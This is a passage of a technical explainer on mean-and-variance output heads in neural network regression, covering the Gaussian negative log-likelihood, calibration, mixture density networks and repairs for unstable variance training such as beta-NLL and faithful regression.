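# Mean-and-variance output heads in neural networks: how they estimate uncertainty, and what they miss when inputs are noisy

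## What is a mean-and-variance head, and which uncertainties is it about?

A mean-and-variance head is the last stage of a neural network that predicts a continuous quantity, such as a distance or a price. For each input, it outputs a mean, which is the prediction, and a variance (the square of a standard deviation), which estimates how far the observed value will scatter around the prediction. Papers use the terms mean-variance networks, mean-variance estimation and heteroscedastic regression. A plainer name is "two-headed network", with one head for the mean and one for the variance. Such networks are useful when a decision depends on the likely size of the error as well as on the prediction. For example, a radio engineer has to add a safety margin to a predicted signal, and the right margin depends on how wrong the prediction may be.

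### From one output to two

An ordinary regression network has a single output. Training adjusts its weights to minimize the average squared difference between the output and the recorded value, called the target. When the same input has several different targets, the output that minimizes the squared error is their average. Nix and Weigend, who introduced the two-output design in 1994, therefore described the ordinary network as predicting the mean of the target distribution at each input.

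A predicted mean alone doesn't show how far the true value might be from it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes a network that estimates distance from an image. A richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident estimate, but a featureless wall should not. Suppose the network outputs 3 metres for both. The true distance might be between 2.9 and 3.1 metres for the textured scene and between 1 and 6 metres for the wall, but a robot that receives only the number 3 has no reason to slow down for the wall.

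An obvious way to estimate uncertainty is to measure the network's typical error on held-out data and attach the same margin to every prediction. This margin can be right on average but too wide or too narrow at almost every input. Suppose the targets scatter with a standard deviation of 1 at half of the inputs and 3 at the other half. A margin of about ±4.9 contains 95% of all targets, but it contains practically every target at the less noisy inputs, where ±2 would be enough for 95%, and only 90% at the noisier ones.

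A two-headed network lets the margin vary with the input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lays out the standard design for students. A shared trunk turns the input into a list of features and passes them to both heads. The mean head is linear, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so it can take any value. The variance head also starts from a weighted sum, but a variance cannot be negative, so another function must make the result positive. *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) uses the softplus function, ln(1 + e^c), where c is the weighted sum. It turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.007. Kendall and Gal instead treat the second output as the logarithm of the variance, which avoids a possible division by zero during training.

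The two outputs, the mean μ(x) and the variance σ²(x), define a normal (Gaussian) distribution for the target at input x. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% interval runs from μ(x) − 1.96σ(x) to μ(x) + 1.96σ(x). The network learns the variance from the size of its errors, usually by minimizing the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, so the training examples don't need variance labels.

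### A straight line with noise

The ideas are easiest to follow on a problem with a known answer:

y = 2x + e

In this example, the target is y = 2x + e, where the true input x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error e is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5). For now, the network receives x exactly. With enough data and successful training, the mean head outputs 2x and the variance head outputs 0.25 for every input. At x = 1, the prediction is 2 and the 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 2.98. The targets have a total variance of 4.25, of which 4 comes from x and 0.25 from the error, so even a perfect predictor leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained.

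Noise of constant size, as in this example, is *homoscedastic*, and a single variance for the whole dataset would work as well as a variance head. Noise is *heteroscedastic* when its size depends on the input. For example, Valdenegro-Toro notes that the error of laser range sensors usually grows in proportion to the distance. If the standard deviation of e rose from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, the variance output would have to rise from 0.25 to 1 over that interval.

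### Noise in the data and doubt about the model

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading comes out slightly different. Averaging many readings may give a better estimate of the table's length, but each new reading will be as noisy as the first.

*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. A classifier trained on one picture of a cat and a hundred pictures of dogs will fail on many cats. Retraining it with more cat pictures reduces these errors.

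The straight-line example has both kinds of uncertainty. The variance of 0.25 is aleatoric and would remain even after a million examples. Uncertainty about the slope is epistemic and shrinks with more data. A line fitted to 25 points typically misses the true slope of 2 by about 0.1, and a line fitted to 2,500 points misses it by about 0.01. A variance head has no separate output for this uncertainty. Kendall and Gal state that a network with a single set of trained weights does not capture epistemic uncertainty, even when it predicts a variance. The usual remedies compare several models, such as an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting weights.

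Epistemic uncertainty is better understood as uncertainty that the right data can reduce, not simply more data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from input 0, where the labels are coin flips, but the prediction is for input 1, where a fixed but unknown bit determines the label. The uncertainty about that label is epistemic, since anybody who knew the bit would have none. A single example at input 1 would reveal the bit, while a billion more at input 0 would reveal nothing about it. An engineer who responds to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data may therefore gain nothing.

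The boundary between the two kinds also depends on how the problem is described. A standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), warns against treating them as absolute. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the type of model and the features available to it. If the error e in the straight-line example came from unrecorded changes in temperature, it would be irreducible noise for a network that receives only x. If the inputs also included a thermometer reading, the network could learn to predict it.

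Noise can also be in either the inputs or the outputs. Nevin and colleagues use a line much like the one above, y = mx, to create one dataset with *output noise*, where they add a random number to y and leave x exact, and another with *input noise*, where they add it to x and leave y exact. In radio planning, an imprecise signal meter would produce output noise, and wrong building heights on the input map would produce input noise. In both cases the variance head describes scatter in y, and the network has no output for an error in x. According to Nevin and colleagues, most earlier work put the noise on y, and noisy inputs had received little attention.

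### Coverage and calibration

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the stated interval contains the value of interest. *Calibration* is how well the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. To check calibration, Valdenegro-Toro builds intervals at a series of confidence levels (10%, 20% and so on), measures the coverage at each, and plots coverage against confidence level. A well-calibrated model gives a diagonal line. Points below the diagonal mean that the model is overconfident and its intervals are too narrow.

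A newly trained variance head can underestimate uncertainty substantially. *The segmentation ceiling* (Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues, 2026) estimates ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood pumped out with each heartbeat, from ultrasound video. Intervals that should have contained about 95% of the test values contained 74%. Scaling all the variances by one factor, fitted on separate validation videos, raised test coverage to 93%.

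A single factor widens every interval in the same proportion, so it cannot change how the network ranks cases by uncertainty. Predicted standard deviation correlated only modestly with actual error (0.29), which was enough to identify groups of less reliable readings but not to establish that an individual patient's reading was reliable. Predicted uncertainty was higher for patients with low ejection fractions, who are harder to assess and also rarer in the dataset.

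### What people use the heads for

Path loss is the weakening of a radio signal between transmitter and receiver, measured in decibels (dB). Planners add a margin to the predicted loss so that a link still works if the actual loss is higher. Ethier (2025), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, trained small two-headed networks on measurements from drives through six British towns and cities. The inputs were frequency, distance and the total depth of obstacles along the signal's path, and each round of testing used a place left out of training. The root-mean-square error was 7.4 dB. The 95% intervals covered 95.1% of the measurements and had a mean width of 29.6 dB.

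An earlier network with the same inputs but a constant variance makes a fair comparison. Its error was also 7.4 dB, and its intervals, all 27.0 dB wide, covered 93.2%. Most of the gap in coverage comes from overall width, since widening the constant intervals to about 29 dB would close it if the errors are roughly normal. The variance head also lets the width vary by location. On Ethier's map of one square kilometre of city, the intervals range from 25 to 45 dB, so a planner could use smaller margins at some spots and larger ones at others. However, Ethier reports coverage only as an average over the test measurements, so it is unclear whether the narrow and the wide intervals each cover 95%.

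In electricity-price forecasting, adding an output for the spread has improved the point forecast. *HALO* (Cataldo, 2026) added one to three existing networks and tested them on five markets. The point forecast improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. The average squared error fell by 16.5% for the network trained with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and by 2.6% and 3.7% for the two networks with Gaussian variance outputs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to the random starting weights.

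Results in other fields are mixed. Kendall and Gal report gains of 1 to 3% on computer-vision tasks from modelling the noise in the data, which reduces the influence of noisy examples on training. But Ethier's point predictions were no more accurate than those of the constant-variance network, and in the heart study, the share of variance explained on test videos fell from 0.803 to 0.755 when the researchers replaced the single output with two. Cataldo acknowledges similarly negative results in a 2023 study by Stirn and colleagues, but suggests that electricity prices are a favourable case because their volatility changes over time, which gives the second output something to learn. This is plausible, but Cataldo did not test it on series with steady volatility.

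The layout of the heads seems to matter less than these differences between fields. Ethier got the best results from one network with shared hidden layers, while two separate networks had an error of 8.3 dB and varied much more from run to run. Cataldo found little difference between the two layouts. Separate networks did slightly better but used roughly twice as many parameters.

Ethier found the highest predicted variances on links with a clear line of sight, which are physically the easiest to predict but were scarce in the training data. Ethier interprets these variances as a sign of how little the model had learned about such links. That would make them epistemic, although in the standard account the variance head estimates only aleatoric noise. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes the variance as absorbing all of the remaining prediction error, which the method then treats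 as aleatoric. If that is correct, an interval can have good coverage even when its width has little to do with noise in the data.

The other open question is what happens to the two outputs when x itself is noisy. In the straight-line example the network receives the true x, but real inputs come from instruments and maps that have errors, and an ordinary two-headed network receives no indication of how large those errors may be. Valdenegro-Toro suggests supplying the measurement noise as another input, expecting that noisier readings will then lead to wider predictions, but most networks in use have no such input.

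## How does a network learn a variance that no label states?

Each training example pairs an input x with one observed target y, so it doesn't show how much other targets at the same input would vary. The loss function compares the mean head's squared errors with the predicted variance, and training adjusts the variance until the two match on average.

### From the normal distribution to the loss

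The outputs μ and σ² define a normal distribution, whose density at the target y is

p(y | x) = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The density is high when the target was likely under the predicted distribution. Training looks for the weights that make the product of all these densities as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a good fit into a low number. With r = y − μ for the error, or residual, the result for one example is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL):

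NLL = ½ ln σ² + r²/(2σ²) + ½ ln 2π

The constant ½ ln 2π, about 0.919, does not affect training. The deep-learning library PyTorch leaves it out by default in its built-in version of this loss, *GaussianNLLLoss*.

The error term, r²/(2σ²), shrinks as the variance grows, so on its own it would reward an infinite variance. The log term, ½ ln σ², grows with the variance and prevents this. Suppose the residual is 2:

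| Standard deviation σ | Log term | Error term | Loss without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the residual. The derivative with respect to the variance confirms that this is the exact minimum:

∂NLL/∂σ² = (σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴)

The derivative is negative when σ² is smaller than r² and positive when σ² is larger, so moving σ² toward r² lowers the loss. The loss is smallest at σ² = r².

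If the same input has several targets, the best variance is the average of their squared residuals instead of r². For targets of 8, 9, 11 and 12 and a prediction of 10, the squared residuals are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the best variance is 2.5. In general, the best variance at an input is the expected squared residual there.

This result doesn't require normally distributed noise. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives the expected value of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is twice the NLL without its constant. If the targets have mean m and variance s², the expected score is

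((m − μ)² + s²)/σ² + ln σ²

The average loss depends only on the mean and variance of the targets, whatever the shape of their distribution. It is lowest when σ² = s² + (m − μ)², so the variance output equals the noise variance only if the mean output is right. If the prediction in the example above were 11 instead of 10, the best variance would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, even though the targets are the same.

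In most datasets each input occurs only once, and a single squared residual is a poor estimate of the variance. In the straight-line example, where the noise has a variance of 0.25, half of the squared residuals are below 0.11 and one in twenty is above 0.96. The variance head can still learn the variance because it is a fairly smooth function of the input. Similar inputs get similar variances, so the output for each input ends up near the average squared residual of the inputs around it. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend point out that the variance head's weight updates are the same as those of a separate network trained with the squared errors as targets. They write that maximizing the likelihood "invents" a target for the variance. Boyd and White (1994), in *Estimating data dispersion using neural networks*, likewise reported variance estimates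 "learned without explicit targets".

The predicted variance also affects how the mean head learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ has magnitude r/σ², so the same residual r produces a gradient 16 times as large where σ = 1 as where σ = 4. Nix and Weigend call this weighted regression, because the examples that the network can predict well get the most weight. If the variance is constant, all examples have equal weight and the loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

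### Keeping the variance positive

Nix and Weigend kept the variance positive with an exponential. Kendall and Gal predict the log variance s, which is mathematically the same choice because the variance is then e^s. The loss becomes ½e^(−s)r² + ½s. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same output.

The exponential grows so fast that it turns a weighted sum of 100 into about 2.7 × 10^43, which is more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, while softplus returns 100. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) therefore treats softplus as a numerically stable approximation to the exponential. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), the softplus output is the precision, 1/σ², so the loss multiplies the squared error by the output instead of dividing it by a variance.

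Both functions allow variances very close to zero. If the mean head hits a target exactly, only the log term remains, and it has no lower limit. It is −6.9 at a variance of 10^−6 and −13.8 at 10^−12, so a network could keep lowering its loss by predicting ever smaller variances for that one example. Setting a minimum variance prevents this. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, add 10^−6 to the softplus output, and PyTorch's loss raises any variance below 10^−6 to that value. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) adds 10^−3 to the standard deviation, which gives the same minimum variance.

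How small such a floor is in practice depends on the units of the target. A variance of 10^−6 corresponds to a standard deviation of one metre if the targets are in kilometres, and one millimetre if they are in metres. If the instrument's precision is known, using it to set the floor is less arbitrary.

### How much the two heads share

Nix and Weigend gave the variance its own hidden layer, which received both the inputs and the features that the network had learned for the mean. Without this layer, the variance could only be the exponential of a weighted sum of the features learned for the mean, and in their experience the results were worse. They thought two fully separate sets of hidden units were the right choice when the mean and the variance depend on the inputs in unrelated ways.

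Most current networks share more than this. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, observe that practitioners typically just add a second output node to an ordinary network. This costs almost nothing, but the shared features may not suit the variance. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* illustrates the problem with targets of the form

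y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε

where ε is standard normal noise. The mean depends only on x₁ and the spread only on x₂. A trunk trained for the mean alone can discard x₂, and a variance head attached afterwards has no way to recover it. Training both heads together reduces this danger, because the NLL also rewards features that improve the variance.

A variance head that takes the softplus of a weighted sum of the features can fail even when the features retain the right information. Its output can only rise steadily in one direction, so it cannot represent a variance that grows in every direction away from some central region. Adding a hidden layer to the head, like Nix and Weigend's, removes this limitation.

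Separate networks avoid both problems. They also let an engineer limit the complexity of each function separately, which Sluijterman and colleagues recommend because the mean and the variance may not be equally smooth. If the noise has constant size, for example, the variance is flat even when the mean is complicated. However, both networks may have to learn the same features.

No single layout did best in every experiment. In Ethier's path-loss study, the shared network did best, a partly shared design came second with an error of 7.7 dB, and the separate networks did worst. Ethier suggests that having to serve both outputs kept the shared network from learning overspecialized features. But all three designs had about 4,500 parameters in total, so each separate network had only half as many, which may explain some of the gap. For the simplest of Cataldo's price forecasters, full-sized separate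 networks were clearly better on the validation data but only slightly better on the test data. A shared trunk is a reasonable default, and separate networks are worth trying when there is enough validation data to compare the two.

### Three phases and two halves of the data

Nix and Weigend warned against minimizing the full loss from the start. Early in training, the mean head makes large errors in some regions only because it has not learned them yet. The network would estimate a high variance in those regions, which would give their errors little weight in the loss, and it might never learn them. Nix and Weigend therefore split the data at random into halves A and B and trained in three phases.

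- In Phase I, they trained only the mean, on half A, with ordinary squared error. They stopped when the error on half B was lowest.
- In Phase II, they froze the mean, attached the variance's hidden layer and trained it to predict the squared errors on half B, using half A to decide when to stop. The variance output started from the average squared error on half B.
- In Phase III, they split the data into two new halves, released all the weights and minimized the full NLL on one half. They stopped when the loss on the other half was lowest.

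Swapping the halves in Phase II matters because a model's errors are smaller on its own training data than on new data. In a linear regression with 20 fitted coefficients, 100 training points and a noise variance of 0.25, the average squared residual is 0.20 on the training targets and 0.30 on new targets at the same inputs. A variance fitted to the training residuals would therefore be a third too small for new data, and the shortfall grows as the model becomes more flexible.

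Half B isn't completely fresh after the swap, because it was already used to decide when to stop Phase I. Phase III also fits the mean and the variance to the same examples again, so from then on only early stopping protects the variance from shrinking. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* applies the idea more strictly to modern networks, by fitting the variance only on data that played no part in fitting the mean.

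Nix and Weigend first tested the method on artificial data, for which the true mean and noise variance were known. The inputs x lay between 0 and π/2, the mean was sin(3x)·sin(5x), and the noise variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02 depending on x. The network had ten hidden units for the mean and another ten for the variance. They trained it on 1,000 examples and evaluated it on 100,000 new ones. In the table, "cost" is the average NLL including the constant, and "squared error" is expressed as a fraction of the targets' total variance.

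| Stage | Cost on new data | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| After Phase I | 0.882 | 0.593 |
| After Phase II | 0.566 | 0.593 |
| After Phase III | 0.462 | 0.570 |
| True mean and variance | 0.441 | 0.563 |

Phase II closed about 70% of the gap to the ideal model, entirely by improving the variance, because the mean was frozen. In Phase III the predicted means improved too, mainly in the regions with little noise, but they became slightly less accurate where the noise was large. At the end, the ideal model gave the new targets a density only about 2% higher than the network did (as a geometric mean), compared with 55% higher after Phase I.

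The predicted spread was also about right. On the new data, 67.0% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. The correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the actual size of the error was 0.55. Even the true standard deviation reached only 0.58, because each error is a random draw. Correlations like the 0.29 in the heart study therefore need comparing with what a perfect variance head could achieve on the same data, which is rarely known outside simulations.

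These were favourable conditions, with a single input and normally distributed noise. The second test used a recording of a laser's fluctuating intensity from the Santa Fe forecasting competition. Nix and Weigend interpolated the 1,000 available points to get 31,200 training patterns, each with 25 past values as inputs. The only known noise was a rounding error of at most 0.5 in the recorded values, so they set the minimum variance to 0.25.

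The predictions again improved with training, and squared error was about 11% lower after Phase III than after Phase I. The predicted standard deviations were less reliable. On the training patterns, 69.4% of errors were within one standard deviation and 94.9% within two. On about 24,000 later patterns, these shares fell to 63.1% and 88.0%, so errors beyond two standard deviations were more than twice as common as a normal distribution implies. Nix and Weigend link this to errors that were not normally distributed. The drop from the training patterns suggests that the predicted variances were also too small for new data.

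They state that the variance output here is the sum of the noise in the system and the misspecification of the model, meaning the error that remains because the network has the wrong function. In their map of the predictions, the standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 6.92. A standard deviation of 6.92 is a variance of about 48, and rounding can explain a variance of at most 0.25, so nearly all of it must be model error. They used the output to find where the network approximated the laser's behaviour badly. For example, the variance was high around sudden changes in the oscillation.

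### What a mean and a variance leave out

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues justify the NLL as a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. But a network that outputs only a mean and a variance can match only those two properties of the true distribution. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) makes the same point about the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is proper but not strictly proper because any other distribution with the right mean and variance scores equally well.

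When targets are skewed, a prediction interval can have nearly the right overall coverage and still be wrong at both ends. Suppose waiting times average one hour and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones rare. Their standard deviation is also one hour, so an ideal two-headed network gives a 95% interval from −0.96 to 2.96 hours. This interval contains 94.8% of the waits, so a coverage check would not reveal a problem. But waits can't be negative, so all those outside the interval are long ones. Someone who plans around the upper limit would expect 2.5% of waits to exceed it, when 5.2% do.

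Targets with two peaks are worse, because the mean may be a value that rarely occurs. *Beyond the Mean* (Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which x is roughly the square of y. At x = 4, the target is close to either 2 or −2. The best mean is 0 and the best variance is about 4, so the predicted distribution is highest where there are no targets. The variance correctly describes the targets' distance from 0, but the output can't distinguish two precise alternatives from one very noisy value.

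A normal distribution is adequate for many problems. Ethier divided the path-loss errors by their predicted standard deviations and found an average skewness of 0.31 and a kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails, of 0.22. Both are 0 for a normal distribution, and values below 1 are usually considered close to normal.

When tails are heavier, another single-peaked distribution may be enough, and Nix and Weigend note that their method works with any single-peaked distribution. Cataldo's forecasters use the Laplace distribution, for which the loss is ln b + |r|/b + ln 2 and the best scale b is the average absolute residual. Cataldo recommends choosing between distributions by their NLL on validation data. The comparison has to include the constant terms because they differ (0.919 for the normal distribution and 0.693 for the Laplace).

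Several peaks call for a more flexible output. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, proposed one in the same year as Nix and Weigend. A mixture density network describes the target by a weighted sum of normal distributions:

p(y | x) = α₁·N(μ₁, σ₁²) + α₂·N(μ₂, σ₂²) + …

The network outputs a mean, a variance and a weight α for each component, and the weights add up to 1. All three outputs can change with the input, so the distribution may have one peak at some inputs and three at others. The training loss is again the negative log-likelihood. With a single component, this is the Gaussian NLL, so Bishop and Qazaz describe Nix and Weigend's network as a special case.

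Bishop demonstrated the difference by training a network to predict t from x on 1,000 points from the curve x = t + 0.3·sin(2πt), with a little noise added. At x = 0.5, t has three possible values, near 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79, and a mixture of three components recovered all of them. Bishop then reduced the same mixture to its overall mean and variance at each x, which is what an ideal two-headed network would learn. The result described the data poorly wherever t had several possible values.

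The added flexibility makes training harder. Engineers must choose the number of components in advance. According to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), too few limit what the network can express, while too many make training unstable. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, describe runs in which one component spreads over several peaks and the mixture ends up as a single normal distribution. Their remedy rescales each component's gradient, and training converges up to ten times faster.

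Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues avoid mixtures because of this instability. They keep a single output and penalize batches whose predictions are distributed differently from the targets. This spreads the predictions over both peaks, but each input still gets only one number, so a user cannot see that a particular input has two possible answers. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, consider mixtures underused and recommend them for scientific problems with at most about 20 outputs and fewer than 10,000 training examples. On such problems, mixtures did as well as or better than flow matching, a modern generative method. Nix and Weigend were also concerned about scarce data, but they chose a single normal distribution because estimating a distribution's full shape takes far more examples than estimating its width.

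## Why is the variance head hard to train, and which repairs work?

The Gaussian NLL is lowest at the right mean and variance, but training often doesn't reach them. Training can give too little weight to points that the network fits badly early on, the predicted variances can collapse towards zero once the network overfits, and the features learned for the mean may not suit the variance. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, March 2026) discusses all three problems and compares several repairs.

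Neglect and collapse both follow from the gradients of the loss. For one example with residual r = y − μ, these are

∂NLL/∂μ = −r/σ²

∂NLL/∂σ² = (σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴)

Both have the variance in the denominator, so the size of every training step depends on a quantity that the network is still learning.

### Neglected points

If the variance head keeps up with the errors, σ² is close to r², and the NLL gradient for the mean has a size of about 1/|r|, so worse predictions get weaker corrections. Suppose a network predicts one group of points with a typical error of 0.01 and another with a typical error of 0.3. With squared-error loss, the gradient for the mean is 30 times as large for the badly predicted group. With the NLL and matching variances, the gradient is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the well predicted group and 0.3/0.09 ≈ 3.3 for the badly predicted one, so it is 30 times as large for the well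 predicted group.

This weighting helps when large errors come from noise but does harm when they come from a part of the function the network hasn't learned yet, and the loss is the same in both cases.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how badly training with the NLL can go on an easy problem. Their targets followed the curve 0.4·sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. A network trained with the NLL had still not fitted part of the curve after 10 million updates.

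The network began by fitting roughly the best straight line, with a predicted variance that matched the errors around it. Errors above and below the line balanced, so the gradients did little to bend it. Once the network fitted a stretch at the left end, the predicted variance there fell, and the gradients from that stretch outweighed the rest. For the mean head, dividing the error by the variance has the same effect as drawing training examples with probability proportional to 1/σ². By the end of training, a given point in the unfitted stretch was effectively sampled about a hundredth as often as it would be under uniform sampling.

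The neglected points may be the important ones. In a simulated task, a network trained to predict how a sliding object would move assigned high variance to a fraction of the data and learned little from it. Seitzer and colleagues found that those points were the ones with non-trivial physical interactions.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, argue that the NLL harms rare cases most, because they tend to have large errors. Their repair gives uncertain and rare examples more weight instead, by multiplying the squared error by 1 + w·σ, where w is larger for rarer target values. On a dataset of face photographs, this cut the average error for ages with fewer than 20 training examples from 13.4 to 10.8 years, and an additional loss term that reshapes the features cut it to 9.9. The full method did slightly worse for common ages (6.98 against 6.74 years). These comparisons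 are with squared-error training, so they show that extra weight on hard and rare cases helps, but not how much harm the NLL would have done.

### Collapsing variances

A network with enough parameters can pass through every training target, noise included. All residuals are then zero, and the gradient for the variance becomes 1/(2σ²). This gradient is always positive, so every step lowers the variance. It also grows as the variance shrinks, so the variance falls faster and faster. The errors on new data don't shrink with it, so the loss there can be very large. An error of 0.3 with a predicted standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 450 to the NLL.

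Setting a minimum variance keeps the loss finite, but the predicted variance then stays at that minimum regardless of the real noise. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* proves that the loss without a penalty has no finite minimum for sufficiently flexible functions, so the problem lies in the objective rather than the optimizer.

The effect is large on QM9, a dataset of small molecules with computed properties. Jordahn and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way to predict the energy of the highest occupied orbital, and measured a test NLL of 281. When they multiplied all the variances by a single constant, fitted on hold-out data, the NLL dropped to −1.94. The network had learned a good deal about which molecules were harder to predict, but the overall scale of its variances was far off. The collapse hardly occurred on two tabular datasets,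 California Housing and Year, probably because training stopped before the networks could fit every training point.

### Features that serve only the mean

In the earlier example y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, a trunk trained only for the mean can discard x₂, the input that sets the noise. Binary classifiers are less prone to this problem because a single output determines both the predicted class and the confidence, whereas a variance head's output is not determined by the predicted mean. A smooth classifier therefore has to pass through low confidence when its prediction changes from one class to the other.

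Jordahn and colleagues trained networks for the mean alone on 13 prediction targets and then attached variance heads to different layers. A linear head always did worse on the last layer than on the best intermediate layer, but a small nonlinear head on the last layer closed the gap completely for ten targets and partly for another. In most cases, the last layer still contained the information needed to predict the variance, but in a form that a linear head could not extract. The information seemed to be lost for only two targets, the enthalpy of molecules and the age of faces.

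However, a nonlinear head did well only with a carefully chosen weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and failed badly otherwise.

### Repairs that change the gradients

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

β-NLL = ⌊σ^(2β)⌋ · (½ ln σ² + r²/(2σ²))

The brackets mark a *stop-gradient*, which means the program uses the current value of σ^(2β) but treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradient for the mean then has size |r|/σ^(2−2β), so β sets how strongly the variance affects it.

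- At β = 0, the loss is the plain NLL.
- At β = 0.5, the gradient is |r|/σ. In the example with errors of 0.01 and 0.3, the two groups pull equally hard.
- At β = 1, the gradient is |r|, the same as for squared error. The variance head still learns, and its gradients still reach the shared trunk.

The extra factor changes the size of each example's step but not its direction, so the best variance for a given residual is still r². The β-NLL value doesn't measure model quality, so an engineer has to monitor the ordinary NLL during training.

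In 2022 the method clearly improved on the plain NLL. On a simulated robot arm, β = 0.5 raised the likelihood and cut the root-mean-square error from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 of squared-error training. But it did not match the accuracy of squared-error training everywhere. Across 12 small benchmark datasets, squared-error training was the most accurate or tied for most accurate on all 12, β = 0.5 on seven, and the plain NLL on five.

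Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further and removed the variance's influence on the mean altogether. They call a two-headed network *faithful* if its mean predictions are at least as accurate as those of the same network without the variance head. Their algorithm makes two changes at every training step:

1. Multiply the mean's gradient by σ², which leaves the plain residual.
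2. Block the variance head's gradient before it enters the shared trunk.

The trunk and the mean head then receive exactly the updates they would get without the variance head. With the same starting weights and random seed, the predicted means are identical at every step, so Stirn and colleagues could prove faithfulness instead of only testing for it. Both changes are necessary. At β = 1, the β-NLL makes only the first, so its variance head can still change the trunk in ways that make the mean predictions worse.

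The gains over the plain NLL were sometimes large. On a ship-propulsion dataset with targets scaled to unit variance, the root-mean-square error was 0.025 for the faithful network and 0.533 for the plain NLL. The plain NLL matched the best mean predictions on only one of 11 datasets. The drawbacks of the guarantee are that a faithful network can never predict better than the mean-only network and that its trunk isn't trained to help predict the variance, which makes the problem of missing features worse.

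For data on atmospheric particles, *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains the mean with squared error and the variance with the NLL, as in the faithful method, but scales the variance's gradient to a tenth of its strength before it reaches the trunk.

Another approach changes what the network outputs. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* credits it to Immer and colleagues. The two outputs are the *natural parameters* of the normal distribution:

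η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²)

The mean is then −η₁/(2η₂) and the variance −1/(2η₂). Since η₂ must be negative, *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) computes it as −½·e^c, where c is the raw output. In these terms, the gradient of the NLL is μ − y for η₁ and μ² + σ² − y² for η₂. Neither gradient is divided by the variance, so a high variance no longer shrinks the learning signal.

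*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses natural parameters because training the mean and variance together is known to be unstable. However, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that natural parameters could reduce accuracy on data without noise, although training with the usual mean-and-variance loss gave more accurate predictions there than training with squared error.

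| Method | Size of the mean's gradient | Variance's gradient into the trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NLL | \|r\|/σ² | Unchanged |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | \|r\|/σ | Multiplied by σ |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | \|r\| | Multiplied by σ² |
| Faithful regression | \|r\| | Blocked |
| Natural parameters | \|r\|, acting on μ/σ² | Present, in terms of η₂ |

None of these changes stops the variances from collapsing. A network that fits every training point has zero residuals under all of them.

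### Penalties and priors

The obvious defence against collapse is to limit how closely the network can follow the training data. *On the Effect of Regularization* uses separate networks for the mean and the precision (1/σ²) and penalizes the weights of each:

loss = NLL + a·‖θ‖² + b·‖φ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights of the mean network, and ‖φ‖² is the same sum for the precision network. A very large a makes the mean constant, so the network models all variation as noise, while a very large b makes the variance constant.

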